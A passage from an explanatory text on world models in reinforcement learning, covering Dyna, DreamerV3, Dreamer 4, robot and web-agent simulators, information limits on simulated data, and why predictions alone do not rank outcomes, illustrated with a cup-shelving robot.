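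The original MuZero computes a single next latent state for each action. This works for chess, where a move has one result, but not for a cup that may or may not spill. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two extensions that would matter for the robot. Stochastic MuZero handles chance events, such as dice rolls in backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, such as motor commands.

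### Predicting a web page before the click

Decision-time planning also works for agents that operate software. Predicting the effects of actions is useful on websites because some actions are hard to undo. Suppose a web agent has to remove one item from an order of three. A language model proposes clicking "Cancel order", clicking "Remove" beside the item, or opening the returns page. A second language model, trained on records of browsing, serves as the world model and describes the likely result of each action. It predicts that "Cancel order" would cancel all three items, "Remove" would leave two in the order, and the returns page would show a form. A judge, which could be another language model, scores how well each predicted result fits the instruction, and the agent clicks "Remove".

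The web agent in Wu and colleagues' RLVR-World experiments also used a world model to compare actions. Even with the better of its two world models, it failed at about six tasks in seven. That figure doesn't show how many failures the world model caused, since a planner also fails if the right click isn't among the proposed actions or if the judge rates the wrong page highest.

A language model can also write the transition rule as a program, for example in Python. Researchers call this program a code world model. A search algorithm can run it thousands of times without calling the language model for each prediction, and a programmer can read and correct it.

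### Dyna's mixture of real and simulated steps

A planner repeats much of its work each time the agent meets a similar situation. Richard Sutton's Dyna instead uses the model between real steps to improve what the agent has learned. In its simplest version, Dyna keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, and now and then a random one. It observes the reward r and the next state s' and corrects its table:

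Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The agent also records in its model that action a in state s led to s' and r. It then draws several earlier state-action pairs at random, looks up their results in the model and applies the same correction to each. After these simulated steps, it takes another real step.

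Suppose the robot needs three actions to shelve the cup (grasp, carry and release), and only the release earns a reward, of 10. All the Q values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. After the first success, the Q value of releasing is 10, but the values of grasping and carrying are still 0, because the next action's value was 0 when the robot corrected each of them. Without a model, the robot needs a second success to raise carrying to 9 and a third to raise grasping to 8.1. With Dyna, it can make both corrections after the first success without moving its arm, if it happens to draw "carry" from its model and then "grasp".

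Dyna's table of remembered results is a very limited model, and *Reinforcement Learning* points out that drawing single steps from it amounts to replaying old experience. A neural network can also estimate the results of actions the agent has never tried in a given state, and it can continue from its own predictions for several steps while following the agent's latest policy. Later versions of Dyna replaced the table with neural networks, and one of them, MBPO, uses several networks whose predictions differ. These versions still train the policy on both real and simulated data. Some researchers recommend increasing the share of real data as training goes on, so that the model's errors don't limit the final policy.

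### DreamerV3's latent rollouts

DreamerV3 relies much more on simulation. Besides its world model, it has an actor, which is the policy network, and a critic, which estimates the return that the actor will get from each latent state. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*, describes how the actor and critic learn from rollouts in the latent space.

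Each rollout starts from a moment of recorded experience, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The actor samples an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward r and the chance c that the episode continues. The actor then samples another action from the new latent state, and the process repeats for up to 16 steps. The agent doesn't use the decoder here, which saves the computation needed to draw images. The network that predicts rewards learned from real ones, so a cup robot of this kind would have to spill something before it could learn the penalty for a spill.

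Sixteen steps is a short horizon. DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. The critic has to supply what lies beyond the end of the rollout, and the λ-return combines its estimates with the predicted rewards:

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t+1 + λR_t+1]

R_T = v_T

Here v is the critic's estimate, T is the last step of the rollout, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. (The formula in *Nature* has v_t instead of v_t+1. The version here follows the usual definition, which uses the value of the state that the action leads to.) With λ at 0, the return is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of everything after it. With λ at 1, the return uses all the predicted rewards and adds the critic's estimate only at the end. Hafner and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in their preprint. Over a full rollout of 16 states, this gives just under half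 of the weight to the estimate that uses every predicted reward, and the rest to estimates that use fewer.

For the cup robot, take a rollout in which grasping and lifting succeeds. The first step earns −1. The second earns −1 + 10 = 9 and ends the episode, so c is 0 and R₂ is 9. Suppose the critic had estimated only 5 for the state in between. If γ is 1 to keep the sums simple, then

R₁ = −1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 9 = 7.8

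With λ at 0, R₁ would have been 4, and with λ at 1 it would have been 8. Early in training the critic's estimates are poor, which is a reason to prefer a high λ. But a single rollout can also be misleading. If the model had sampled a spill at the second step, R₁ would have been −20.7, even though grasping is the right choice. The critic's estimates reflect many rollouts, so they reduce the effect of chance outcomes like this one.

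The critic learns to predict the λ-returns. It outputs probabilities over a range of possible returns instead of a single number, because returns often fall into separate groups. For example, one attempt at grasping the cup returns 8, −2 or −22, but never the average of 5. The critic also learns from the recorded trajectories and their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the simulated ones, so it still combines real and simulated experience as Dyna does.

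The actor learns from the difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 4 and the λ-return is 7.8, the action did 3.8 better than estimated, and training makes it more likely in that state. If the λ-return is lower than the estimate, training makes the action less likely. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps the actor from settling on one action too soon.

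Designers would normally have to adjust the size of that bonus for each task, since a difference of 3.8 is large in one game and negligible in another. DreamerV3 divides the difference by S, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, so multiplying all large rewards by 100 hardly affects the balance between the reward and the bonus. DreamerV3 does not divide when S is below 1, because when the agent has found almost no reward, enlarging tiny differences would mostly enlarge noise.

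### What DreamerV3 and M³ achieved

Techniques like this one let Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for tasks as varied as two-dimensional arcade games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. In their tests on 14 tasks, each technique mattered a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others. In each of eight domains, they compared DreamerV3 with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a world model, and with the best specialised agents. DreamerV3 beat PPO in all eight and mostly matched or beat the specialists. On the 30 maze tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than two older agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, did after a billion.

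On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames each, DreamerV3 did better overall than MuZero. In the preprint's table, it scores higher on Frostbite (41,888 against 17,087) but lower on Breakout (384 against 799) and Beam Rider (37,073 against 201,154). Breakout depends on a small ball, and a reconstruction loss tends to neglect small objects. This may partly explain the lower Breakout score, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

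The best-known result is in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player must collect a series of items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, in a new random world each time. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison did. According to Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which learned from recordings of people playing, used 720 processors for the same time.

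Finding a diamond once is a lenient standard, though. In the preprint, the trained agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Their average return was 9.1, against 7.1 for IMPALA and 5.1 for PPO, with one point for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond. The researchers also made the task easier by making blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally means holding a button down for hundreds of steps, and an untrained agent with 25 actions has about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing that by accident. The agent learned "from scratch" how to get from one item to the next, but it didn't have to work out what to aim for, because the reward function gave points for every item on the way.

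M³, a more recent agent, learns quickly. *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Atari 100K, a set of 26 games with about two hours of play in each. Its median score was at human level, and it did better than humans in 13 of the games. Cohen and colleagues report that no earlier agent that used a world model without planning at decision time had reached a human-level median. The median is a stricter measure than the mean, which a few very high scores can raise.

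M³ converts each observation into a short sequence of symbols, or tokens. Its world model predicts the tokens of the next observation in parallel instead of one by one, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. The controller is trained entirely inside this model, using λ-returns much as DreamerV3 does. Cohen and colleagues train the tokenizer, the world model and the controller separately, so they can add a new kind of input without redesigning the rest. They also add a bonus to the predicted reward wherever four copies of the prediction layer disagree, which draws the agent towards situations the model hasn't yet learned to predict well. They train the model more often on examples that it predicts badly. With these changes, M³ also outperformed comparable agents in a set of simulated robot tasks and in Craftax, a survival game.

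The comparison leaves out agents that search at decision time. One of them, EfficientZero, extends MuZero and held the best result on Atari 100K when Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature*. They caution that a direct comparison is difficult because EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data.

### Computing cost, speed and a change of task

Benchmark scores don't show which use of a model is better. DreamerV3 beat MuZero on the long Atari test but scored lower than EfficientZero on the short one. On 20 simulated robot tasks, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when both received readings of the robot's joints and movements, and beat it when both worked from images. TD-MPC2 plans at decision time with help from a learned policy. These agents also differ in their networks and training losses, so the scores don't isolate the effect of planning.

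A planner that uses the cross-entropy method to test 1,000 plans of 15 steps in each of ten rounds would run 150,000 model steps for every action. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need three million model steps per second, although it can run many of them in parallel. DreamerV3 is faster because it only has to encode the new image and run the actor once per action.

DreamerV3 needs extra computation during training to get this speed. For Atari it makes about 1.5 million updates. If each update starts a rollout from all 1,024 recorded moments in its batch, training takes about 25 billion imagined steps. The planner in the example would take the same number of imagined steps in about two and a quarter hours of acting. This comparison is rough, since it ignores the computation for the updates themselves and assumes models of equal size, but it suggests that training in imagination takes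 less computation overall for a robot that will do one job for months. Practising in a model still takes more computation than training without one. Hafner and colleagues report that PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a typical setting, as long as the environment itself ran fast enough.

Some systems reduce the computation needed for planning by planning selectively. MuZero uses its move probabilities to steer its search away from unpromising moves. Zidan and colleagues describe FutureX, a driving system that runs its world model only when the scene is complicated.

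Planning has a clear advantage when the task changes. If the cup robot's owner issues a new reward function, a planner can use it for the next decision, provided that the world model has kept the information the new reward depends on. An actor trained under the old reward would keep doing the old job until it was retrained. It could retrain in the existing model, which is still better than learning without one. Without a model, as Oh notes, a new task means learning a new policy from scratch through real interaction.

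In practice, the planner's advantage is often smaller than this, because a short plan relies on the estimate V̂ for what happens after its last step, and V̂ still reflects the old reward. If the owner now wants the cup in the dishwasher, 40 steps away, a 15-step planner will choose badly until someone retrains V̂ or the planner looks further ahead.

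## What simulation saves in data, and what data it still needs

A robot that practises handling cups in its world model breaks no real cups, and nobody has to put the cup back on the table after each attempt. But the model has to be trained on recordings of real cups. How much data the model saves depends on what one counts, and people who say world models reduce the need for data may be making any of three claims.

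People who say that simulation saves data may mean that the agent needs fewer real trials to become skilled. They may also mean that an agent limited to a fixed dataset can learn to behave better than the behavior recorded in it. Or they may mean that engineers can use a trained policy to find where the model is wrong, and record new experience only there.

Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 played about 1,400 hours of Minecraft while it learned to find diamonds. OpenAI's VPT, which has no world model, played 194,000 hours after learning from recordings of people. DreamerV3 had simpler controls and an easier version of the game, so the world model doesn't account for the whole difference, but the comparison is still evidence about the saving in real trials.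 It isn't evidence about learning from static datasets, because DreamerV3 kept collecting new data as it trained.

### Copying the recordings and improving on them

The simplest way to use a static dataset is imitation, or behaviour cloning. A network learns to output the action that the recorded person took in the same state. This method needs no reward or world model, but the network copies bad habits along with good ones. It also performs worse in states missing from the recordings. A small error leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is worse, so the errors grow.

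Suppose Anna and Ben have each controlled the cup robot remotely and recorded the same number of attempts. Anna grips the cup by the handle, which holds nine times in ten, and then approaches the shelf from the side, which works four times in ten. Ben grips the rim, which holds half the time, and approaches from the front, which works nine times in ten. Anna therefore succeeds in 36% of her attempts and Ben in 45%. A clone that copies both equally succeeds in about 40%, and one that copies only Ben succeeds in 45%. Gripping the handle and approaching from the front would succeed in 81%, but neither Anna nor Ben ever tried that combination.

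A world model fitted to both sets of recordings can predict that 81%, and a policy trained in the model with a reward for a shelved cup can discover the combination that achieves it. The prediction is right only if the approach from the front works as well with a handle grip as it did with a rim grip, which the model has to assume because no recording confirms it. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the recorded steps can find the same combination without a world model, if it treats the two grips as leading to the same state. A world model also lets the policy try an action that neither Anna nor Ben took.

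### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft recordings

Dreamer 4 (September 2025) is the best-known test of whether a static dataset is enough. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 90% of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players had recorded for VPT, and kept the rest for testing. The recordings contain video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events. Dreamer 4 had no access to the game until the evaluation. Unlike DreamerV3, it had to craft items by using the mouse in the game's menus. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond this way.

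Dreamer 4's training has three phases. In the first phase, one network learns to compress each video frame, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. At this point Dreamer 4 is a world model in the narrow sense, with no task and no reward.

In the second phase, the researchers add an input that names a task and train the system to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. The parts that predict actions and rewards can use everything the frame predictor computes, but the frame predictor has no access to the task. Naming a task therefore can't make the simulated world more favourable to that task, whereas a caption could in Genie 4's robot experiment.

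The third phase is training in imagination. The rollouts and λ-returns work much as in DreamerV3, but the researchers use only the sign of the difference between the return and the estimated value. They sort the imagined states into a set D⁺, where the return was at least as high as the estimate, and a set D⁻, where it was lower, and minimise

L = 0.5 × avg over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) − 0.5 × avg over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + 0.3 × avg KL[π ‖ π_clone]

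The first two terms make the actions in D⁻ less likely and those in D⁺ more likely. Because the size of the difference doesn't matter, a task with large returns can't crowd out the rest. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the clone of the second phase, which keeps it near behaviour that the recordings cover. (Other methods make the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar states, for a similar reason.)

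Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond, and used the game's event log to reward the moment a player completed one. The reward is binary and sparse, with nothing given for partial progress. Nobody had to label thousands of hours of video by hand, but only because the recording software already registered these events, whereas a kitchen camera doesn't record when a cup has been shelved.

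During the evaluation, Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, starting with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with diamonds, so it did not have to work out the steps to a diamond either. Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in new random worlds, starting with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained the item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
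|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned clone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone trained from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clone built on Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Clone built on the world model, without task prompts | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clone built on the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of web video labeled with actions that another network had guessed. Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model from Google.

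The last two rows differ only in the training in imagination, which raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29%. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13.3. It made no difference on the easiest items, since the clone already collected a log in nearly every episode.

Other parts of the system mattered at least as much. Building the clone on the world model instead of training it from scratch raised the iron-pickaxe rate by 16 percentage points, so learning to predict video improved plain imitation before any imagined practice. Without the task prompts, the same clone almost never obtained an iron pickaxe, so much of Dreamer 4's success depends on a list of goals that the researchers wrote.

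Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate for diamonds comes from seven successful episodes. If the clone were equally good, Dreamer 4 would have obtained all seven diamonds by chance about one time in 128, so the improvement is probably real, though the exact rate is uncertain.

Dreamer 4 clearly does better than a policy that copies the recordings, but there is no sign that it does better than the people who made them. It finds a diamond in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes, while an experienced player takes 20 minutes on average. Training in imagination therefore closed only part of the gap between the copying policy and the human players. All the baselines learn by imitation, and none applies reinforcement learning to the recordings without a world model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain required imagined rollouts or just a reward.

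This way of learning also needs an accurate model. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several Minecraft models and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the next best, the large version of Oasis. That model tended to add whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Even Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. The researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, compared with a single graphics processor for DreamerV3.

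### How many recordings need action labels

Most video on the internet comes without a record of the actions taken. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained further models on all the video while supplying the actions for only part of it. They compared predicted frames with real ones over 16 steps, which is less than a second of play. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them. A model given ten hours of actions scored 53% on PSNR, which measures pixel error, and 75% on SSIM, which compares local structure. With a hundred hours, it scored 85% on PSNR and 100% on SSIM.

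They also withheld every action recorded in the Nether and the End, two regions of the game that look nothing like the ordinary landscape. The model was trained only on video of these regions, yet it still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM there. When the researchers had earlier left out the Nether videos as well, the model predicted the Nether poorly. The model could apply the effects of mouse movements learned in one region to another, but it needed video to learn what the Nether looks like.

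Action labels are hard to collect for robots too, so this result is encouraging for learning from web video. But the test covered only prediction. The agent that found the diamonds was trained with all the action labels, and its imitation phase needed at least some of them.

### Recording a robot's mistakes

Most robot recordings show successes because engineers usually collect them for imitation. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, existing video models often show a successful grasp even when the gripper closes slightly beside the object. A policy trained in such a model is rewarded for grasps that would fail on a real robot.

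To address this, they deliberately recorded near-successes. They first trained a video model on 35,000 clips from a hand-written simulator, covering 23 tasks. For each new task they then added about 50 successes and 50 failures, most of the failures being near-successes. They tested how often the model correctly predicted success or failure for recorded actions. On the real robot it was right for 90% of the clips, but only for 54% when they left out the near-successes. If successes and failures were about equally common, 54% is little better than guessing.

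Liu and colleagues used the model to train a vision-language-action policy for two tasks on a real arm, placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. All the reinforcement learning took place in the model. They then ran the improved policy on the arm, added its successes and near-successes to the dataset, and retrained both the model and the policy from the same starting points. They tested each version in 30 physical trials per task.

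| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup onto plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Cube into dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Over both tasks, successes rose from 12 in 60 trials to 23 and then to 31. The overall gain is too large to be luck, but the second round's gain of eight could be chance. Still, some direct evidence suggests that the new recordings helped. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, a motion whose result the model predicted wrongly. With recordings of this mistake in the dataset, the model predicted such cases better, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

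The LIBERO benchmark gives an idea of how much skill is lost by practicing in a learned model instead of the true environment, because LIBERO's true environment is also a simulator. Practice in the learned model raised average success on six tasks from 83% to 96%, over 500 trials each. Practice in the LIBERO simulator reached 98% to 99%, but those results cover every task in each group, while Liu and colleagues picked only two from each.

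In *World-VLA-Loop*, reinforcement learning runs without the robot between rounds. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot running and uses the world model to get more training data from each real trial. It slightly varies the actions in a stretch of movement that the arm has just performed, and the world model predicts what the cameras would have seen. A separate reward model labels the result as a success or a failure. At most 30% of the training data is synthetic, and the share is lower while the policy is still uncertain. *WorldSample* also balances synthetic successes and failures to keep the policy from becoming too optimistic.

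Xue and colleagues tried this on five real tasks, among them pressing a toaster button, fitting a block into a hole and moving a ring between the pillars of a Tower of Hanoi. Training for each task began with 20 human demonstrations, and a person could step in as it went on. Average success was 82%, compared with 56% for a standard method that learns on the robot without a world model. The abstract gives the gain as 28%, but the averages differ by 26 points. They don't report how many trials these percentages are based on, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

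The saving in real experience was smaller than the reduction in training steps. Training steps fell by 59%, from 56,000 to 23,000, but training time fell by only 23%, from 83 minutes to 64, and Xue and colleagues equate the 23% with the saving in physical interaction. On the ring task, the saving was 20 minutes out of 140.

Xue and colleagues also measured how much the real trials improved the world model. When it was trained on the demonstrations alone, its predictions had a PSNR of 10.3 decibels, hardly better than the 8.5 of the general video model they started from. When it was trained on recordings of the policy's own trials instead, the PSNR was 28.4, and the squared error was about 65 times smaller. Much of this improvement probably came from the wider range of behavior in the trials, since demonstrations show a narrow set of competent movements, while a policy that is still learning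 also produces misses and recoveries. But the test clips were also recordings of real trials, which gave the model trained on such trials an advantage, and the trials may also have supplied more data.

Synthetic data can also waste time. On the block-fitting task, adding it without controls gave 86% success after 69 minutes, while the method without a world model took 60 minutes to reach 63%. With both controls, WorldSample reached 95% in 30 minutes. Keeping only one control gave 61% or 76% success, depending on which one was kept, which was worse than having neither. Either the controls depend on each other or the measurements are noisy.

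A comparison method, WMPO, trained its policy almost entirely inside the same world model, without further use of the robot. It averaged 69%, less than WorldSample but more than the method with no model. However, its world model had already learned from real trials, so those trials count toward the data it needed.

### Ten million trajectories for language agents

Recordings of failures are useful for language agents as well. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes world models trained on about 4,000 attempts at simulated science tasks and website tasks, including failed ones. A model trained to copy the recorded actions would do better without the failures, but a world model can learn from them what a poor action leads to.

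*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), published by Alibaba in June, is the largest project of this kind. Given the history of a session and an agent's next action, the model writes what the computer would return, such as the output of a command, a page of search results or the next screen of a phone app. It learned from more than 10 million recorded trajectories in seven kinds of environment. Some came from public logs and the team's earlier work on agents. To record the rest, the team ran real terminals, browsers, phones and desktops, and had agents carry out invented tasks on them around the clock.

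The Qwen Team simulates environments that already exist because a simulator gives engineers more control. It describes this choice as "Not for Cost Reduction". An engineer can instruct the simulator to return an error, hide part of an answer or invent a whole world. The method still requires real interaction, and the Qwen Team doesn't claim otherwise.

The abstract claims gains that "surpass real-environment training alone", based on a search experiment. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, and trained an agent to answer questions about them using a simulated search engine. They instructed the simulator to keep full answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open pages to find them. They trained a second copy of the agent on a live search engine. Within the first 60 training steps, the copy trained in simulation reached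 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of 200 real search tasks, while the copy trained on the live engine reached 45.6%.

That result comes from one benchmark and a short period of training. Both agents learned to search less often. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, while the one trained on real results dropped to 1.5 because the short extracts often contained the answer. The advantage may therefore come from withholding answers from the extracts, not from the simulation. An engineer could shorten a real search engine's results in the same way, but the team didn't test that.

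In another experiment, agents practised using software tools in a simulator. Their score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 when the simulator had no detailed instructions for each task, but rose to 36.1 when it did. The instructions described the contents of databases, the permissions and the errors to inject. The Qwen Team had derived them from sessions in which strong agents solved tasks with real tools. Without them, the simulator had to predict what was in the database. The team calls this initial state the bottleneck of the approach.

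With a good simulator, a small amount of real data can be enough to improve an agent. In one study, an agent practiced in 4,000 simulated environments made from a small pool of real sessions on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents. The practice raised its scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55. When an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator, the first score rose by just over a point and the second did not rise.

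### Whether simulation creates data

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) says a robot's world model should provide "data amplification", meaning extra demonstrations or trajectories that the model synthesises. The term is apt because synthesising data, like amplifying a signal, adds no new information and strengthens the noise as well.

Information theory makes this precise. Let E stand for the facts about an environment, D for the recorded data, B for everything built into the model beforehand (its architecture, the engineers' assumptions and any earlier training), and S for the simulated rollouts. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y reveals about X on average. If the rollouts depend only on D, B and random numbers, then

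I(E; S) ≤ I(E; D, B)

By the data processing inequality, any number of rollouts from the model can't provide more information about the environment than the data and the built-in assumptions did.

Suppose the cup robot has pushed a cup 100 times and succeeded 50 times. The estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A model fitted to these pushes can simulate a million more, and their average will have a standard error of 0.05 points. But that smaller error applies only to the estimate of the model's own success rate. The real success rate may still differ from the model's by 5 points or more, and halving the 5-point standard error would require 300 more real pushes. Counting the simulated pushes as real would understate the error by a factor of 100.

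Video leaves out some facts, however long the recording. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes video as a partial and lossy record of the world, in which actions and physical states often go unobserved. A model then has to infer a cup's weight, for example, from how far the cup slides.

Simulation can still be useful, because the inequality limits only how much information is available, and using that information takes computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet finding good moves takes extensive search. Recordings can likewise imply a better policy than any they show, as Anna's and Ben's did, and imagined practice is one way to find it. Dreamer 4 made more iron pickaxes than its clone, although both learned from the same recordings.

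A world model can generalise beyond its recordings by relying on assumptions built into its design. For example, a model that has seen mouse movements in one part of Minecraft predicts their effect in another because its architecture treats both parts alike. Such an assumption supplies knowledge missing from the data if it is correct, but otherwise the error recurs in every simulated rollout. Earlier training can't always supply the missing knowledge either, as the general video model's poor predictions for Xue and colleagues' robot show.

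The agent trained in the Qwen Team's fictional worlds did better on the real web because it had learned how to rephrase a query and when to open a page, not because of the invented facts it practised on. It could learn these skills in simulation because the simulator had been trained on millions of real trajectories that showed how search tools respond. Using invented facts also keeps the agent from answering from memory and from later mistaking a simulated result for something true about the world. The simulator is weak on real facts. In the team's own evaluation, it scored 38 out of 100 for predicting search results, the lowest of its seven domains.

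### Which needs fall and which move

Simulation most clearly reduces the trial and error a policy needs in the real environment. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the arm moved for recordings and tests, while the thousands of small adjustments in between ran on graphics processors. A world model can also predict nearly as well when little of its data has action labels. Tasks that share an environment, as Dreamer 4's 20 tasks do, can share one model and its data.

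Whether a model saves data overall depends on how many tasks share it. If a model takes 100 recordings to build and saves 40 real trials on each task, the savings exceed the recordings by the third task. The robot systems have hardly reached that point. Liu and colleagues needed 80 to 100 new recordings for every task, and Xue and colleagues have so far tested WorldSample only within single tasks and fairly fixed scenes.

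When an agent learns in a model, the model must be trained on examples of failure. An agent that learns by trial and error on a real table produces its own spills and learns from them, but one that learns in a model depends on recorded spills, or something close enough to them. New kinds of spill also become relevant as its policy changes during training, so the robot projects keep returning to the arm for more data. An agent with an intrinsic reward for novelty could look for gaps in the data by itself, but it would still have to look in the real world.

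Training in simulation also needs success labels, because without them the imagined rollouts can't be scored. Dreamer 4's labels came from a game log, and Liu and colleagues' came from a mark of success or failure on each recording. Policies still need testing in the real environment too, because a high success rate inside the model shows only that the policy works there. Liu and colleagues tracked their policies' progress on the arm's tasks in simulation, but the results they report come from physical trials.

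## Why a prediction of consequences does not rank them

An agent would need success labels even if its world model made no mistakes. It is tempting to think otherwise, since a robot that foresaw every spill would presumably avoid spilling. But a forecast that a push has a 30% chance of ending in a spill is just as useful to someone who wants a puddle. The argument that prediction alone can't rank outcomes has four premises and a conclusion:

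1. A world model estimates what follows from each action.
2. The same estimate is compatible with any reward function.
3. To choose an action for its consequences, an agent needs a ranking of those consequences.
4. Minimising the prediction loss does not produce such a ranking.
5. Therefore the ranking comes from some other source.

The argument uses the narrow definition of a world model, which excludes the reward. It doesn't specify the other source of the ranking, which could be an engineer's reward function, a user's instruction, a judge trained on human ratings, or some process inside the agent. Identifying that source requires examining the particular system. Even in active inference, where the model contains the preferred observations, those preferences must have a source.

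### The return as rewards times visits

The claim that one set of predictions fits any reward function has a short proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, writes the value of a policy π as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions. F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. Computing F requires the policy, the starting state, the transition rule and the discount, but not the reward. R assigns a number to each state and action, and the transition rule does not restrict those numbers.

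Now take two policies with different visit counts, F₁ and F₂, and set the reward to R = F₁ − F₂. The difference between their values is

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = Σ (F₁ − F₂)²

This is positive, so the first policy is better. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the second policy better by the same amount. The transitions are identical in both cases, so even a perfect model of them does not determine which policy is better.

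For the cup robot, the visits reduce to three numbers per action: the chance of shelving the cup, the chance of a spill, and the number of steps. Under the owner's original rewards, grasping was best. Suppose the owner is now in a hurry and doesn't mind a wet floor. A shelved cup still earns 10, but a spill costs nothing and each step costs 5:

Push: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 1 × (−5) = 0

Grasp and lift: 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 2 × (−5) = −2

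Wait: 1 × (−5) = −5

The robot now pushes the cup. With no spill penalty, the best action switches between grasping and pushing at a penalty of 3 per step, where both earn 2. An owner who wanted the cup left on the table could make waiting the best action by giving −10 for a shelved cup and keeping the original penalties.

If every reward is zero, all three actions earn zero. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a value function "trivial" when it gives every policy the same value. The planner then needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first action on its list. Better predictions won't help it choose, because every outcome it could predict has a reward of zero.

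Some rankings of policies can't be produced by any reward function that adds up rewards for single steps. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between pushing and grasping, its visit counts are halfway between those of the two policies, so its return is too. No such reward function can make the coin toss strictly better than both. An owner might still prefer it, for instance to have the robot handle cups in as many different ways as possible, but that preference depends on the overall pattern of visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents a method for this wider class of objectives, which don't come from the predictions either.

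### Choice without a ranking, and loss without a preference

An agent can act without ranking anything, either by choosing at random or by copying Anna's recorded movements. The premise about choice therefore applies only to agents that select actions for their results. An agent that copies Anna will often look as if it wants the cup on the shelf, but its movements reflect Anna's ranking.

The prediction loss ranks models rather than the consequences they predict. If a model gives a spill a probability of 0.3 and the cup spills, the logarithmic loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The loss is the same if the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the cup landing on the shelf and it lands there. Swapping the labels "spill" and "shelf" throughout the data and the predictions would not change the total loss.

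*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a symmetry of this kind to define goals. A goal-directed agent breaks the symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The paper argues that a classifier trained on log likelihood has no such preference, but that it would have one if its training gave one class twice as much weight.

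That last example is debatable. If engineers double the weight of spills in the loss, the prediction that minimizes the loss for an event with a true probability of 0.3 becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. The owner's robot would then push too rarely, while a robot whose owner wanted spills would push too often. The extra weight distorts the forecast and may well reflect somebody's caution, but it doesn't determine whether a spill is good or bad.

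### Learning first and getting the reward later

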